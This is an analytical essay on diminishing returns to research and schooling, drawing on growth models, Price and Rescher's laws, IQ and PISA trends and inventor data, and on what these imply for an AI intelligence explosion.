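# Diminishing returns in education and research, and what they mean for an intelligence explosion

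## The argument that talent and research run into diminishing returns

Returns diminish when each added unit of one input, with the other inputs held fixed, raises output by less than the unit before. Economists apply this idea to education and research as well as to farms and factories. An extra year of schooling may add less to a population's skills than the year before it did, and the next thousand researchers may add less to knowledge than the last thousand. How far returns have diminished matters for forecasts of economic growth. It also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because trained people built today's AI systems, and those systems now do part of the work of building their successors.

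Jason Crawford's essay *Draft for comment* traces the steps by which research became central to growth theory. In the 1950s Robert Solow looked for the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Economists now call this total factor productivity and use it to measure technology across the whole economy. Between 1909 and 1949 output per worker in the United States more than doubled while capital per worker rose by only about 30%, and Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to technical factors. In 1990 Paul Romer explained that people develop technology on purpose, often for profit. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so having more people look for ideas means more ideas for everyone.

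The pessimistic argument builds on that account. It runs as follows:

- Technology has advanced because a growing number of educated people have done research.
- That number cannot go on growing at its past rate. A country can send only so many of its young people to university, and the world's population is growing more slowly than it did.
- Each researcher's work now yields a smaller proportional improvement in technology.
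- Progress may therefore slow, and since AI is itself a product of research, progress in AI may slow too.

The claim about the supply of people could be true without the claim about the yield of their work, and vice versa. The conclusion about AI also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that people will keep doing the research.

### Three meanings of growth in intelligence

Discussions of this subject use "growth in intelligence" to mean three things that can change independently. The first is a rise in tested human ability, which is how well people do on standard tests of reasoning or knowledge. The second is a rise in the number of highly trained researchers, which can grow tenfold in a country while the average test score stays the same. The third is a rise in the capability of machines, which is the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do.

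Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. If test scores in rich countries stopped rising, we couldn't infer anything directly about the pace of AI progress, although a shortage of able researchers might eventually slow it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes between making an AI system more intelligent and reducing the computation needed to run a system of the same intelligence. Halving the computation each task needs doubles the work the same computers can do, but it doesn't improve any single answer. Ord calls a runaway process of such reductions an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that many recent models of an "intelligence explosion" describe only this process.

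### Saturation and the rising cost of discovery

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, put numbers to the pessimistic argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). His *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) restated the results without the mathematics. The numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, increasing by a factor of a little under a million over nearly 300 years. Price's explanation for this steady growth was that old science led to new science. The average paper was cited about once a year, and a new paper had about 12 references, so the literature grew by roughly a twelfth, or 8%, each year.

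Such a loop can run only while there are enough people and money to sustain it. By 1963 trained scientific workers made up about 2% of the American labour force, according to the review of Price's book in The New York Review of Books, and another century of growth at the old rate would have produced two scientists for every person in the country. Exponential growth therefore had to become an S-curve, in which a quantity rises faster and faster, then more slowly as it nears a ceiling. Price calculated that this transition takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. He thought it had begun in the leading scientific countries around 1950, and so expected the old pattern to break down there 30 to 45 years later.

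World science did not level off on that schedule. *Growth rates of modern science*, an analysis of publications and their cited references, found growth of less than 1% a year up to the middle of the 18th century, 2 to 3% up to the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9% from then to 2010. This is weaker evidence against Price than it may seem, because his 1965 paper expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate while the leading countries slowed. It does bear on the wider argument, because one group of countries can come close to its limit while the world as a whole still has more people to recruit into science.

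Price estimated that in any field, about the square root of the total number of authors write half the papers. In a country with 1,000,000 publishing scientists, 1,000 of them would produce half the literature and probably 70 to 80% of its important content. If the same relation holds as a scientific community expands, the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists. Price also estimated that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Doubling the number of good scientists would then take four times as many scientists and sixteen times as much money.

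The argument's weak point is its inference that, because a few authors dominate a field at one date, the people who join it later will be less able. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested this inference on American academic physics between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose and then fell sharply. They counted the new assistant professors in each year and checked how many published work that drew at least one citation within three years of appointment. The proportion stayed roughly constant, so the number of physicists able to contribute rose and fell with the number hired. This is evidence against the idea that expansion brought in people with nothing to add, but one citation is a low bar, so the result doesn't show whether the number of very best physicists grew in proportion.

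Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, put the difficulty in the problems and not in the people. His book *Scientific Progress* (1978) began from an observation, which Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute summarises: first-rate discoveries had come at a steady rate over time, while the resources going into science had grown exponentially. Both can be true if discoveries follow the logarithm of resources, that is, if

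F = K log R

where F is the number of first-rate discoveries, R is the resources and K is a constant. Each doubling of resources then buys the same number of discoveries as the doubling before it, though it costs twice as much.

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, proposed a mechanism for diminishing returns. Scientists began with what they could observe at ordinary temperatures, pressures and energies, and have since moved to more extreme conditions. Each generation of instruments gives them access to a new range of conditions, where they make the major findings within reach. Further progress then requires instruments that are roughly ten times as powerful and cost more. Rescher compared this process to an arms race against nature. He held that discovery has no absolute limit but becomes increasingly expensive.

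Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law against records of 19th-century physics and mathematics and largely confirmed it. In the early phases of a discipline, a square-root law fitted better, meaning that returns diminished much more gently. (If a field grows from 10,000 people to 1,000,000, the square root rises tenfold and the logarithm by half.) The ratio of results to manpower also fluctuated. In mathematics, the raw count of new theorems and formulas showed constant or even increasing returns, so the law depends on counting only high-quality work.

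Mathematics followed the same pattern as physics in that study. Mathematicians don't need particle accelerators, so Rescher's explanation, which relies on instruments, cannot be the whole explanation. Cotton-Barratt gives a more general one. When a field contains many unrelated problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, people solve the easiest ones first, which produces roughly logarithmic returns whether or not the work needs equipment.

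### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

While Price was describing a loop that would run short of people, the statistician I. J. Good was considering what would happen if machines could do the work instead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that the argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing a successor that is better at design than it is.

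Good's argument relies heavily on his definition, which assumes that people have already built a machine better than themselves at everything. Even granting that, "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose that each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they never add up to more than 2, so every machine can design a better one without causing an explosion. Whether the gains shrink like this depends on how fast the design problems get harder compared with how fast the designers improve. Good does not discuss this in his paragraph. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later framed the question as one of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He treated the answer as an open problem.

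### The idea production function

Economists have an equation that holds both arguments. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and Ord and others have since applied it to AI. It links the flow of new ideas to the research that goes in and to the technology that already exists:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For a whole economy it is total factor productivity; for a single technology it might be the density of transistors on a chip.
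- **dA/dt** is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- **S** is research input, the amount of research labour. In the example below it is a simple count of heads.
- **δ** is a constant that sets how productive a researcher is to begin with.
- **λ** is the return to parallel effort. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the flow of ideas. Below 1 they produce less than twice, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
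- **β** is idea difficulty, or how fast further proportional progress gets harder as technology advances.

Some papers write φ in place of 1−β, so that a low φ in those papers is a high β here.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is the quantity people usually care about:

growth rate = δ S^λ / A^β

Romer's 1990 model corresponds to a β of zero, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1 and a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Romer chose this form partly because it made the analysis easier. Jones objected that it did not fit the 20th century. The United States had under 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly 1,000,000 by 1987, but growth in income per person did not rise anywhere near fivefold. A positive β accounts for growth not keeping pace with the number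 of researchers.

β might be positive for several reasons. Crawford mentions a model by Samuel Kortum in which research is a random search and a find counts only if it beats the best so far, which becomes less likely as the best improves. As a field advances, newcomers also have more to learn before they reach its frontier. If β is between 0 and 1, existing technology still helps researchers make larger absolute improvements, but not large enough to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement. If β is above 1, the absolute improvements shrink too.

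Economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by S. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms.

### A worked example

Take λ = 1 and β = 3. The growth rate is then proportional to S divided by A cubed. For it to stay constant, S must rise exactly as fast as A cubed, and A cubed grows three times as fast as A. So if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 1% a year. The general formula is

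steady growth rate = λ × (growth rate of S) / β

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology grows faster than 1%, A cubed grows faster than S, which slows growth; if technology grows more slowly, the reverse happens. Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers once, then lets the number grow at 3% as before. Technology grows at 2% at first, and the rate then drifts back to 1%. The level of technology ends up about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

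Suppose the number of researchers stops growing when technology is advancing at 1% a year. Each time technology doubles, A cubed increases eightfold, so the growth rate falls to one eighth of what it was.

| | Researchers grow 3% a year | Number of researchers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time for technology to double | 69 years | 233 years |
| Time for it to double again | 69 years | 1,867 years |
| Growth rate after both doublings | 1% a year | 0.016% a year |

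β is 3 in both columns, so diminishing returns are equally steep. With a growing research force, technology improves indefinitely at a third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows. With a fixed research force, the growth rate falls towards zero, but technology keeps improving and eventually passes any given level. Diminishing returns therefore slow progress without stopping it, and how much they slow it depends on what happens to S. Crawford makes the same point against readers who take "ideas are getting harder to find" to mean that stagnation is inevitable. If rising difficulty were the only force, growth would have been fastest in prehistory, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. In fact, growth has sped up over the centuries. Romer calculated that if American income per person had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000,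 too little to survive on.

Rescher's law fits the same equation. With a fixed number of researchers and λ = 1, A cubed eventually rises in proportion to all the research done so far, so each doubling of that total raises technology by the same percentage, about 26% in this example. If a first-rate discovery is one that improves technology by a set percentage, the number of such discoveries eventually grows with the logarithm of total research, as Rescher's law predicts.

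The three meanings of growth in intelligence enter the equation in different places. More researchers raise S when S is a headcount, but abler researchers raise it only if S is adjusted for ability. When the technology is AI itself, A is the capability or efficiency of the machines. Good argued, in effect, that once A was high enough, the machines would begin to supply S. Growth could then speed up without any more people, provided that r (λ/β) is above 1.

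As long as people do the research, S has its own ceiling. A society can increase S for a time by moving a larger share of its workforce into research, and Crawford notes that the number of researchers has kept rising in this way even though world population growth has been slowing for more than 50 years. But the share cannot pass 100%, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If the population also stops growing, the right-hand column of the table applies.

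## What more schooling has added, and why the gains shrink

A country that can't keep adding researchers could try to make each of them more capable through better schooling. That would raise S, adjusted for ability, even if the number of researchers stayed the same, and it would also make people outside research more productive. Economists expect both gains to last but not to keep growing once schooling stops rising.

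The reason lies in how an extra year of school affects output. Studies of earnings usually find that each year raises a worker's pay by 5 to 7%, which economists call the Mincerian return, after Jacob Mincer. If pay reflects productivity, a worker's human capital (the skill that makes work productive) is

h = e^(ψu)

where u is years of schooling and ψ is the return, taken here as 0.06. Human capital then grows at ψ times the annual rise in u. If average schooling rises by one year per decade, human capital grows by 0.6% a year. If average schooling stays at 13 years, human capital doesn't grow at all, and the same would be true at 20 years.

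*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) puts average schooling in the United States at 4 years in 1900 and 13 years by the end of the century. With a return of 6% per year of schooling, the nine extra years made the average worker about 72% more productive. The country keeps that gain as long as people keep getting 13 years of schooling, but the gain doesn't grow beyond 72%. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

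In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, human capital can grow forever. For that to happen, a student whose parents have twice the human capital must learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for this. The model also implies that countries with more schooling grow permanently faster and that growth accelerated during the 20th century as schooling rose, but neither happened. Similarly, long training might double what each researcher can do, but only once.

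### How far schooling and research employment have risen

Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education, and those born in the 1970s spent almost 14. According to Jones, more recent cohorts seem to be getting slightly less than 14. He said that roughly 85% of young Americans finish high school and roughly 33% finish a four-year degree, and described both shares as level since the 1990s. But degree attainment has started to rise again. The National Center for Education Statistics, a US government agency, found that the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 with a bachelor's degree rose from 32% in 2010 to 39% in 2020.

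The rest of the world has much more room to increase schooling. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, who compile international data on schooling, estimated that the average person aged 15 or over worldwide had 3.2 years of schooling in 1950 and 7.8 in 2010. The United States had reached a level similar to the 2010 average by about the 1940s.

Research employs far fewer people than education does. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide, or one or two in every thousand people. In the United States, roughly one worker in a hundred is a researcher. These numbers are still rising, but more slowly than before in rich countries. The table shows annual growth in research employment, using data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

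| | Before 2003 | 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (from 1981) | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| OECD countries (from 1981) | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| OECD countries, China and Russia (from 1991) | 3.2% | 3.0% |

In the idea production function, the steady growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of S, measured here as the number of researchers. If the 38% slowdown in the growth of S in America were permanent, and only American research mattered, long-run growth would also fall by 38%. But ideas spread across borders, and the expansion of research in China has made up for most of the slowdown elsewhere. It is unclear how much of China's research should count, since some of it helps the country catch up with existing technology.

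### Where American growth came from

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its causes. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, start from

Y = K^α (A h N)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, N is hours worked, h is human capital per person, A is the stock of ideas and α is a constant that sets the weight of capital. Dividing by hours worked shows that output per hour can grow for three reasons: more capital relative to output, more human capital, or more ideas. Solow had measured the contribution of ideas only as a remainder, but Fernald and Jones explain it by the number of researchers. When technology grows at a steady rate, A is proportional to S^r, so

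growth of A = r × (growth in the share of workers who do research + growth in the number of workers)

Jones later repeated the analysis for output per person, with a rough allowance for better use of talent. The table gives both sets of results in percentage points of growth per year.

| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–2007 | Output per person, since the 1950s | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
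| Capital relative to output | about 0 | 0 | The ratio settles at a constant |
| Human capital, mainly schooling | 0.4 | 0.5 | Length of life |
| Share of people in work | – | 0.2 | 100% |
| Better use of talent | – | 0.3 | No barriers left to remove |
| Share of workers in research | 1.2 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 | None within the model |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | |

Capital contributed almost nothing because it grew at about the same pace as output. The 0.5 for human capital comes from the Mincerian calculation above, using the low end of the range of returns. The 0.4 comes from a separate index of labour quality, which also accounts for changes such as the age of the workforce. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55% to 62% as more women took jobs, which raised output per person but not output per hour.

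The entry for better use of talent is the least certain. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010, because more people ended up in work that suited them. Mark Bils and colleagues found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to their most productive uses, although at least two thirds of that decline may be measurement error. Jones entered 0.3 but stressed that the figure was uncertain.

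The contribution of research depends on r. Fernald and Jones observed that the number of researchers in advanced countries grew by 4.2% a year while the stock of ideas grew by 1.6%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 0.38. In the later exercise, better use of talent and rising employment accounted for part of total growth, which left 1 percentage point for ideas. Jones assumed an r of one third and workforce growth of 1% a year, so population growth contributed a third of a point. He attributed the other two thirds of a point to a rising research share.

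That division depends on the assumed value of r, and the data could support other values. If r were one half, population growth and the rising research share would have contributed half a point each. Official statistics also miss a lot of research. They usually leave out the work of starting a new firm, and most of the research they record is in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers. If the true research share has risen less than the recorded share, less of past growth was temporary.

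Every source in the table except population growth has a ceiling, and the sources with ceilings account for more than 80% of American growth since the 1950s. Once they stop contributing, growth falls to the 0.3 percentage points a year that come from population growth. Income per person would then take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

The accounting doesn't show when this will happen. Jones allows that the temporary sources might last another 50 or even 100 years, and a research share of 1% is far below its ceiling. If the inputs did level off, though, growth would slow fairly soon. In the earlier example, where β is 3 and growth falls from 2% a year back to 1%, the first half of the fall takes about 14 years.

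### The education plateau

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2012 that six "headwinds" would slow American growth, including a plateau in educational attainment. He pointed to the rising cost of college and poor results in secondary schools. Data from Fernald and Jones support him on the plateau. Years of schooling rose steeply across cohorts of Americans born before 1950, then much more slowly, and not at all for the most recent cohorts, born around 1980.

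When schooling levels off among the young, it can take decades to level off across the workforce, because the average keeps rising as long as retiring workers have less education than those who replace them. Most of that rise is now over. A worker retiring in 2026 at the age of 65 was born in 1961, after the steep rise in schooling from one birth year to the next had ended. *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth* (Fernald, 2016) forecast that income per person would grow by well under 1% a year in the longer run, and named education and demographics as the main causes.

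The average education of workers can also change without anyone learning anything. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels found in *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth* that by 2015, employment had recovered more from the 2007–2009 recession among highly educated Americans than among the less educated. This raised the average by leaving less educated people without jobs.

Gordon was wrong that schooling had reached a plateau, but right that it would contribute less to growth than it had. The share of young Americans with a bachelor's degree grew by 7 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. If each additional graduate spent four extra years in education, this added about 0.3 years to average schooling over the decade, compared with about 0.8 years per decade between the cohorts of the 1880s and the 1970s. Nothing in growth theory requires schooling to stop at 14 years. It could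 rise along with life expectancy, or faster than that for a long time.

Jones objects that years of schooling may be a poor measure of human capital. People in 1900 learned much of what they knew on the job. If schools have since taken over some of that training, total learning rose by less than the attainment figures suggest, and growth will also slow by less as attainment levels off.

### Growth with a shrinking population

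Population growth is the only source of growth in the accounting with no built-in limit, and it is slowing everywhere. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself in the long run. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if births stay below that level and the population shrinks steadily.

A fixed number of researchers can eventually raise technology past any given level, but a shrinking number can't. Suppose researchers remain a constant share of the population, and the population falls at a rate η, so that

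S = S₀ e^(−ηt)

where S₀ is today's number of researchers. If the population falls by 1% a year, all the research that people will ever do from now on equals 100 years of research at today's rate, because the yearly amounts get smaller and add up to a finite total. A finite amount of research can raise technology only to a finite level:

A* = A₀ (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

Here A₀ and g₀ are today's level and growth rate of technology, and A* is the level it approaches but never passes. With β = 3, λ = 1, and both g₀ and η at 1% a year, the expression in brackets is 4 and its cube root is 1.59, so technology levels off 59% above today's level. Half of that gain arrives within about 50 years. If the population falls by only 0.5% a year, the final gain is 91%.

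A shrinking population can cause living standards to stagnate even without steeply diminishing returns. In Romer's model, where β is zero, a population that shrinks by 1% a year ends up only 2.7 times as rich as it is today. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

He used United Nations figures for 2015–2020, when fertility was 2.5 births per woman worldwide, 2.2 in India, 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In 2024, the United Nations estimated that fertility had fallen to about 2.3 worldwide, just under 2 in India, about 1.6 in the United States and about 1 in China. It also projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

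The mathematics is sound, so the result depends on its assumptions. One is that the population keeps falling forever. Jones mentions research suggesting that high-fertility groups might come to make up a larger share of the population, which would eventually reverse the decline. Another is that the share of people who do research stays constant. If that share rose by 1% a year while the population fell by 1%, the number of researchers wouldn't change. Starting from one or two people in a thousand, the share could rise at that rate for 230 years and still be only 1 or 2%. A falling population therefore makes long-run growth harder to sustain, but it doesn't set a limit that anyone now alive is likely to reach. Long before any such limit, the supply of research will depend on how many people get the education and opportunity to do it.

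### The rise and fall of IQ scores

Growth accounting assumes that every year of school adds the same amount of skill. Intelligence tests are one way to check this. Their makers scale the scores so that the average in a population is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. When a test stays in use for decades, the average score can drift from 100.

Intelligence test scores rose for most of the 20th century. Two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, found a rise of about 3 points per decade. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. More recently, scores have fallen in several countries. One systematic review found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and Science Norway describes a study that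 found a decline among nearly 400,000 American adults between 2006 and 2018.

Some researchers argued that the reversal occurred because, if less able parents have larger families, each generation inherits less ability than the last. They thought improvements in health and schooling had hidden this for a time. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of the Ragnar Frisch Centre for Economic Research in Oslo tested this by comparing brothers. A change in which families have children can alter the average across families, but it can't explain why a younger brother scores differently from an older brother with the same parents.

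Norway tests nearly all its young men for military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg linked the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to family records. Among first-born sons, average scores rose until the cohort born in 1975 and then fell. They compared this with the trend between brothers, as they explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). Their simpler method allowed for birth order and assumed that scores otherwise varied at random around a family average. It showed scores rising and then falling, with the same turning point, but the fall was smaller than the one across families.

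They then corrected for three problems, using families whose first two children were both boys. First, the brother of a very high scorer usually scores closer to the average, because part of any extreme score is luck. Second, the gap between older and younger brothers can change over time. Third, more men had no recorded score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw data understated the fall. After these corrections, the trend between brothers completely matched the trend across families.

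This is strong evidence against a genetic explanation for Norway. It also counts against explanations based on immigration, or on anything else that changes which families are in the data without affecting brothers differently. Something in the environment changed between one brother's childhood and the next, but the study doesn't identify what.

### IQ points per year of school

Schooling is an obvious candidate for the earlier rise, since education expanded over the same decades. But people who score well also tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison of graduates and school-leavers would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence*, combined 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to deal with this problem in one of three ways:

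| Method | IQ points per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare adults who had similar scores as children but different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| Compare people before and after a law changed how long pupils stay in school | 2.1 | 48 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

A Norwegian reform shows how researchers use school-leaving laws to estimate the effect of schooling. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but districts made the change at different times, so boys of the same age had different amounts of schooling depending on where they lived. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared the boys' IQ scores at military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General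 Cognitive Ability*.

If each extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1.2 to 2.1 points, schooling would account for a substantial part of the Flynn effect. An increase in average schooling of 0.9 years per decade would add between 1 and 2 of the 3 points per decade that researchers observed. These gains would end if schooling stopped rising, which may help explain why scores stopped going up. A halt in schooling growth can't explain why scores fell, because people haven't been getting much less schooling.

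The estimates in the table get smaller as pupils get older, which is consistent with diminishing returns to schooling, but the methods differ in more than the pupils' ages. The studies of cutoff dates test children shortly after the extra year, and many test reading or arithmetic that the school has just taught. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no such study that followed the children into adulthood to see whether the gain lasted.

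The lowest figure in the table, 1.2, is the most relevant to researchers because it includes the effect of university, but it may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* explains that a childhood test measures ability with some error. Among children with the same score, those who go on to university will tend to be those whose score understated their ability. They would do better than the others at 60 even if university had taught them nothing, and the difference would be wrongly counted as an effect of university.

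Comparing laws that affected pupils of different ages tests diminishing returns more directly. In the meta-analysis, the estimated gain per year was 1.8 points for laws that affected pupils at about age 7 and 2.2 points for those that affected them at 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign that later years add less, but it is too imprecise to rule this out. It also covers mainly pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as the law allowed, few of whom were likely to become researchers. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit of extra years to shrink eventually, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this directly.

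### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this by a general ability that all the tests draw on, in addition to the skills specific to each test. The distinction matters for research because a higher general ability should help with unfamiliar problems, while a better vocabulary might not.

Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, knowledge and reasoning. Schools don't teach most of what a reasoning test contains, so the gains go beyond memorised lessons, but they could still come from several separate skills rather than general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested this on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at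 11 and ten different tests at 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved specific skills directly without raising general ability. The question remains open because few studies have made this comparison, and the childhood score in this one has the same measurement problem as the others.

The Norwegian decline also seems to involve specific skills. The army's test has stayed the same since 1954 and has three parts: figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) concluded in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* that changes in general ability could not account for the changes in score. The fall came mainly from the word and mathematics parts. Earlier Norwegian work, summarised in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, suggested that this was because young men now use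 calculators and phones for arithmetic and some of the words in the test have become outdated.

Obsolete questions can't explain every decline, however. Oberleiter, Patzl, Fries and colleagues compared how three representative samples of German secondary school students, almost 19,500 in all, did on puzzles made of figures. Scores fell by about 5 points per decade between 2012 and 2022, even though the researchers had confirmed that the puzzles measured the same thing in each sample. They tentatively suggest that different mental abilities have become less closely linked, and *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports direct evidence of this. If people are specialising more, scores on one kind of test can fall while scores on another rise, and neither change measures general ability well.

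The Flynn effect therefore may not reflect a century of growth in general intelligence, and its reversal may not be the start of a decline. The economic value of the gains is uncertain too. People with higher IQ scores tend to do better at work, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that tested whether the points people gain through schooling have the same benefit.

### Falling school results

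Tests of school subjects show more clearly what a year of education produces. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and its 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Average scores in OECD countries were the lowest on record in mathematics and reading. The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores by 22 points, or just over a year. Science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025 after a long decline.

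These students had spent about as long in school as their predecessors, so each year taught them less. If losing a year of learning reduces a worker's output as much as losing a year of school, a workforce made up entirely of such students would produce 6 to 9% less. Replacing a workforce takes about 40 years, so the loss would be about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. That is a rough upper estimate, since some students will catch up later. Some of the fall in scores may also reflect less effort on the test. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results* classed 9% of cases as "hasty reading", meaning fast and inaccurate, which is nearly twice the proportion in 2018.

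The decline is not universal. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that reading scores in the United States have fallen by 14 points since 2022, but science and mathematics scores are roughly unchanged. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates improved in all three subjects over the same period. Students in the participating regions of China, which cover only part of the country, averaged 612 points in mathematics, compared with an OECD average of 463.

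For the supply of researchers, the results of the strongest students matter more than the average. PISA reports scores by family background, though it doesn't track who becomes a researcher. In rich countries, children from better-off families are more likely to reach university. Across OECD countries, better-off students' reading scores fell by 20 points between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged students' scores fell by 4. In mathematics, better-off students lost 14 points and disadvantaged students showed no clear change. The oldest students in this group will begin doctoral research in the early 2030s.

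## How much talent is still unused

A country has exhausted its talent when nearly everyone who could do good research is already doing it. Falling test scores can't show whether that has happened, because they measure ability, not what people do with it. Economists have instead compared people who had similar ability when young but grew up in different circumstances, and counted how many became inventors or published research. If the differences between these groups are large, many able people are doing something else, and S could rise without anyone becoming more able.

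### Lost Einsteins

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked US patent records from 1996 to 2014 with tax returns. This gave them data on 1.2 million inventors, defined as anyone who had applied for or received a patent. They also matched 16.4 million Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to their parents. About 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families had become inventors by 2014, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median incomes. White people were more than three times as likely as Black people to become inventors, and 82% of 40-year-old inventors were men.

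To see whether ability explained these gaps, Bell and colleagues used the maths scores of about 430,000 children who had attended New York City public schools. The earliest scores came from third grade, when children are about eight. The researchers gave more weight to high-scoring children from lower-income families, so that the lower-income group had the same distribution of scores as the richest fifth.

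| Children in New York City public schools | Inventors per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Richest fifth of families | 1.93 |
| All other families | 0.52 |
| All other families, weighted to match the scores of the richest fifth | 0.96 |

The weighting reduced the gap from 1.41 to 0.97 per 1,000, so early scores accounted for less than a third of that gap. They accounted for almost none of the gap between boys and girls. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, reports that low-income children who scored in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores.

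By eighth grade, test scores accounted for half of the income gap, which suggests that poorer children fell behind during their school years. *Nature Versus Nurture*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), cites an estimate that ability at birth explains only 5.7% of the demographic gap. The 5.7% figure is much less certain than the others because nobody tested these children before age eight.

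Test scores might miss whatever makes someone inventive. The stronger evidence that upbringing matters comes from what people invent. Bell and colleagues sorted patents into 445 narrow types of technology and found that children tended to invent in the same type as the adults around them. The child of someone with a patent in amplifiers was much more likely to patent an amplifier than an antenna. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many medical device makers are based, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a type of technology if women in their area did, but not if only men did. Genes or good schools could make a child more inventive in general, but they are unlikely to make a child prefer amplifiers to antennas. The published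 version, *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2019), also reports that children who moved to a high-innovation area when young were more likely to become inventors.

Growing up in a place like Austin rather than one like New Orleans raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%. If girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, the gender gap among inventors would be about half as large.

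Other inventors cited patents by women and people from poorer backgrounds about as often as anyone else's. If these obstacles had stopped only less able people, the women and poorer people who still became inventors should have produced better patents than everyone else. Bell and colleagues concluded that the missing inventors include people who would have made important discoveries, whom they call "lost Einsteins".

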